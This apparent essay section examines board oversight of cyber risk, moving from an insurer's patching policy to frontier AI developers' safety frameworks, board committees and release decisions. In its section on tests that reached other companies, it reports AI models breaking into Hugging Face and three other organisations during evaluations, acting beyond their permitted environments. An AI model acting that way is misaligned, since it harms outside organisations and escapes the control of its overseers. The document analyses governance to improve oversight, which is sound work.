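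The insurer can't take everything offline, because customers need to reach the claims portal. It may have an old quotation tool that nobody uses, or an administrator's login page that only ten employees need. Durumeric recommends putting such systems behind a service that checks a user's identity before passing on any request. This usually helps, but the checking service is also exposed to the internet and can have flaws. The NCSC issued its 2024 guidance just after warning that attackers were exploiting Ivanti's Connect Secure, a remote access product. The insurer would have to apply the three-day limit to the checking service too.

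To reduce its exposure, the insurer also needs to know which of its systems are exposed. Censys estimates that many organisations are unaware of up to 80% of their internet-facing systems. Censys sells tools for finding such systems, so it has an incentive to report a large number, and "up to" covers a wide range. Even so, the insurer's value of D includes only flaws on systems that its staff know about, so a forgotten server is not counted in the board's report. Before voting on the limit, the directors should ask who last searched for such servers from outside the insurer's network, and how many they found.

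## The boards of the companies that build frontier AI

The insurer's directors decide how much risk their own company takes, but directors of a frontier AI developer also oversee decisions that change the risk for everyone else. If a developer releases a model that can write an exploit in hours, the insurer's 30-day limit becomes more dangerous, even though the insurer had no say in the release. The developer also has to protect the model from theft and keep its own security tests from harming outsiders, which did not always happen in the summer of 2026.

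A developer bears only part of the loss when one of these decisions goes wrong, so its directors have a weaker financial reason to be careful than the insurer's. Delaware's oversight duty does little about this, because directors owe it to the company and not to strangers whose systems a model attacks. A developer also cannot recover a model that people have downloaded, though it can switch off one that runs on its own servers.

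### Who can stop a release

Large developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they test models for dangerous abilities and what they will do about the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cyber capability. A model is "High" if it can, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release it.

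A release decision goes through four stages:

1. Staff test the model and write one report on its capabilities and another on its safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

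Under the decision rules, directors come last and are not automatically entitled to either report. The committee gets "visibility into processes" and can ask for reports, so it has to know what to ask for. In a separate statement, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could also delay a release until the company had resolved any safety concerns.

Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to approve a model. Anthropic then gave its capability and safeguards reports to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that no board committee had the specific job of overseeing these risks. Anthropic's directors were therefore more certain to receive the information than OpenAI's, but had less clear power to act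 on it. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026, so the approval process may now be different.

The board's role at Google DeepMind is less clear. Stelling and colleagues found a reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to its framework, but no explanation of whether these bodies advise or decide. Google DeepMind is part of Google, so the top board is that of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and it has many other businesses to oversee.

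### What OpenAI has changed since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors, and the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for concessions described in Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the change. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

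On paper, this goes further than anything the law requires of the insurer's board. However, OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, so outsiders can't tell which decisions need approval beforehand.

In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. Material changes to it go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which oversees the most serious risks for EU purposes. OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Three months later it announced that it was rewriting the older framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

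### Scores for twelve written frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI developers manage risk, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the company did not mention the subject, 25% means it addressed the subject partially, and 90% means it covered the subject in comprehensive detail. One or two researchers made the first assessment, and two others reviewed it. Each framework's overall score is the average of its scores on the criteria, weighted by importance.

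They reported board-level risk committee oversight at only three developers: OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Naver, and Anthropic. The other nine scored 10% or less. The count of three is slightly too high, because Anthropic scored 25% for a board that approved the policy and received reports but had no designated committee.

| What the study scored | OpenAI | Naver | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
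|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board-level risk committee | 90% | 90% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 0% | 75% | 10% |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| All risk governance | 35% | 18% | 49% | 12% |
| Whole framework | 33% | 10% | 34% | 20% |

Naver matched OpenAI's 90% for its board committee but scored only 10% for its whole framework, which is a good reason not to treat the committee score as a grade for safety. Anthropic scored poorly on the committee but had the highest governance score of the twelve companies. OpenAI scored zero for internal audit, which matters because a committee without auditors has to take management's account of the safeguards largely on trust.

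The researchers scored only what companies had written, and a developer may do more or less than it publishes. For example, xAI committed to sharing test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the customary report on them. The researchers also could not tell whether a committee asks good questions.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has used its power to delay models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He also reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging, but the public still doesn't know why the committee used its power or whether cyber capability was a factor.

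### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit access to Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer holding back a model because of its cyber abilities. It is weaker evidence about the board, because outsiders cannot tell from the restriction alone whether the directors insisted on it, approved management's proposal or heard about it afterwards. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have made the decision and the directors would have received the reports, but the company had replaced that policy by then.

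Anthropic has widened access to the same capability in stages since April. The later stages deserve as much board attention as the first, because a board that discussed only the April announcement would have overseen the most cautious decision and missed the ones that loosened the restrictions.

Directors could use a dated record of who may use the model, what evidence supports the next expansion of access and who can stop it. They should also hear how the company checks applicants, because restricting access protects outsiders only if attackers cannot get it under another name.

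### Tests that reached other companies

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an internal security evaluation. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during its tests. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced its models' safeguards to measure the full danger, and that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

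OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. Not For Private Gain cites the company's own account, in which staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After an internal server crashed on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. It did not realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face until a week had passed and Hugging Face had made the attack public.

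It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier warnings or had any part in the decision to resume. OpenAI has said only that the committee will oversee the investigation. The equivalent questions at Anthropic are when its directors learned of the three intrusions and whether they approved the conditions for further testing.

The incidents expose a gap in arrangements that centre on releases. The power to delay a launch doesn't help if a model does harm before anyone proposes to launch it. OpenAI's committee also has authority over development, but its members are part-time directors who can't watch individual tests. They depend on staff to tell them when something has gone wrong, and in June the staff didn't think the problem was serious enough for them to stop.

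A reporting rule would help more than another general power. A board could require that testing stop whenever an agent gets outside its permitted environment, that the committee's chair be told within a day, and that someone outside the testing team approve the restart. Such a rule, similar to the insurer's rule for emergencies, would have forced OpenAI to get a second review before 7 July, although the second reviewer might have reached the same conclusion.

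### How much discretion chief executives should have

Developers have reasonable arguments for letting the chief executive decide. Managers know the technology better than part-time directors do, and a dangerous flaw may need a response within hours. OpenAI's framework allows urgent reviews in such cases. It also lets the chief executive act without the Safety Advisory Group, so that the group cannot block a decision by delaying its advice. Stelling and colleagues, who criticise vague commitments, accept that some discretion may be practical when the science is this uncertain.

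OpenAI has also invited more outside scrutiny. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of frontier training. In November it announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Such assessors could give directors information that doesn't come from management, particularly if they can take bad news straight to the committee.

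Critics reply that most of the checks on the chief executive are under the chief executive's control. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can overrule them. When Not For Private Gain published its report in September, Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The deadline for adding a second was a month later. The critics also found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff to help the committee supervise the company, so the committee may lack the people to use its broad legal mandate.

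OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Its handling of Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, shows how much discretion that wording leaves. In August, OpenAI said Astra might have reached the Critical level and paused some training and testing. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability.

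Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI did all this without first updating the framework, and improvised the safeguards. It is right about the order, since OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It is less clear that OpenAI broke a commitment, because the company did announce safeguards for Astra and the framework does not specify where it must record them. But a rule gives a board little to enforce if it lets management both choose the safeguards and decide whether they are adequate.

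Competition makes the problem worse. OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It would have to disclose the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk had not risen meaningfully. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. The reasoning is that one company's restraint achieves less once others have released the same capability. But each further release still gives attackers another way to get it. A chief executive who is losing customers to that competitor is badly placed to judge that risk alone, so the committee should have to approve any such change in advance.

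Disputes with safety staff have made the critics' case look stronger. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which the company denies. In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who appealed directly to the Safety and Security Committee. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts.

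OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The researchers have an interest in the dispute, and their letter doesn't prove that OpenAI fired them for raising concerns. The committee should still find out whether other staff now keep quiet, because OpenAI's directors could miss a dangerous test, just as SolarWinds' directors never heard about the company's weak password. Anthropic's 2025 policy at least let staff report violations anonymously, with a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

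On balance, the critics are right about the most dangerous models. Chief executives can reasonably decide on ordinary releases if directors see the evidence. But a Critical model, or a restart after a test has harmed someone, should require the committee's prior approval, because a later reversal may not come in time to protect outsiders. OpenAI's committee may already have the right to give or withhold that approval under the unpublished contract. If so, publishing the relevant terms would answer much of the criticism.

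### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission may get answers that the companies have not volunteered. In October its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and came after the companies' voluntary disclosures were judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

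As of 6 December 2026, the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson said it was "currently assessing the replies". The Commission also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any EU-based organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

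The Commission may struggle to show that the AI Act applies, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers have disputed such a broad reading of the Act.

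OpenAI's own framework covers models that the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, if the risk comes from their getting around oversight. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that includes a model under test. If the Commission decides that it does, the board of OpenAI Ireland will have to explain what it knew, because OpenAI made that board responsible for overseeing these risks in Europe. Neither company's directors need to wait for that decision to tighten the rules for tests, since the break-in did Hugging Face the same harm whether the work counts as research or deployment.
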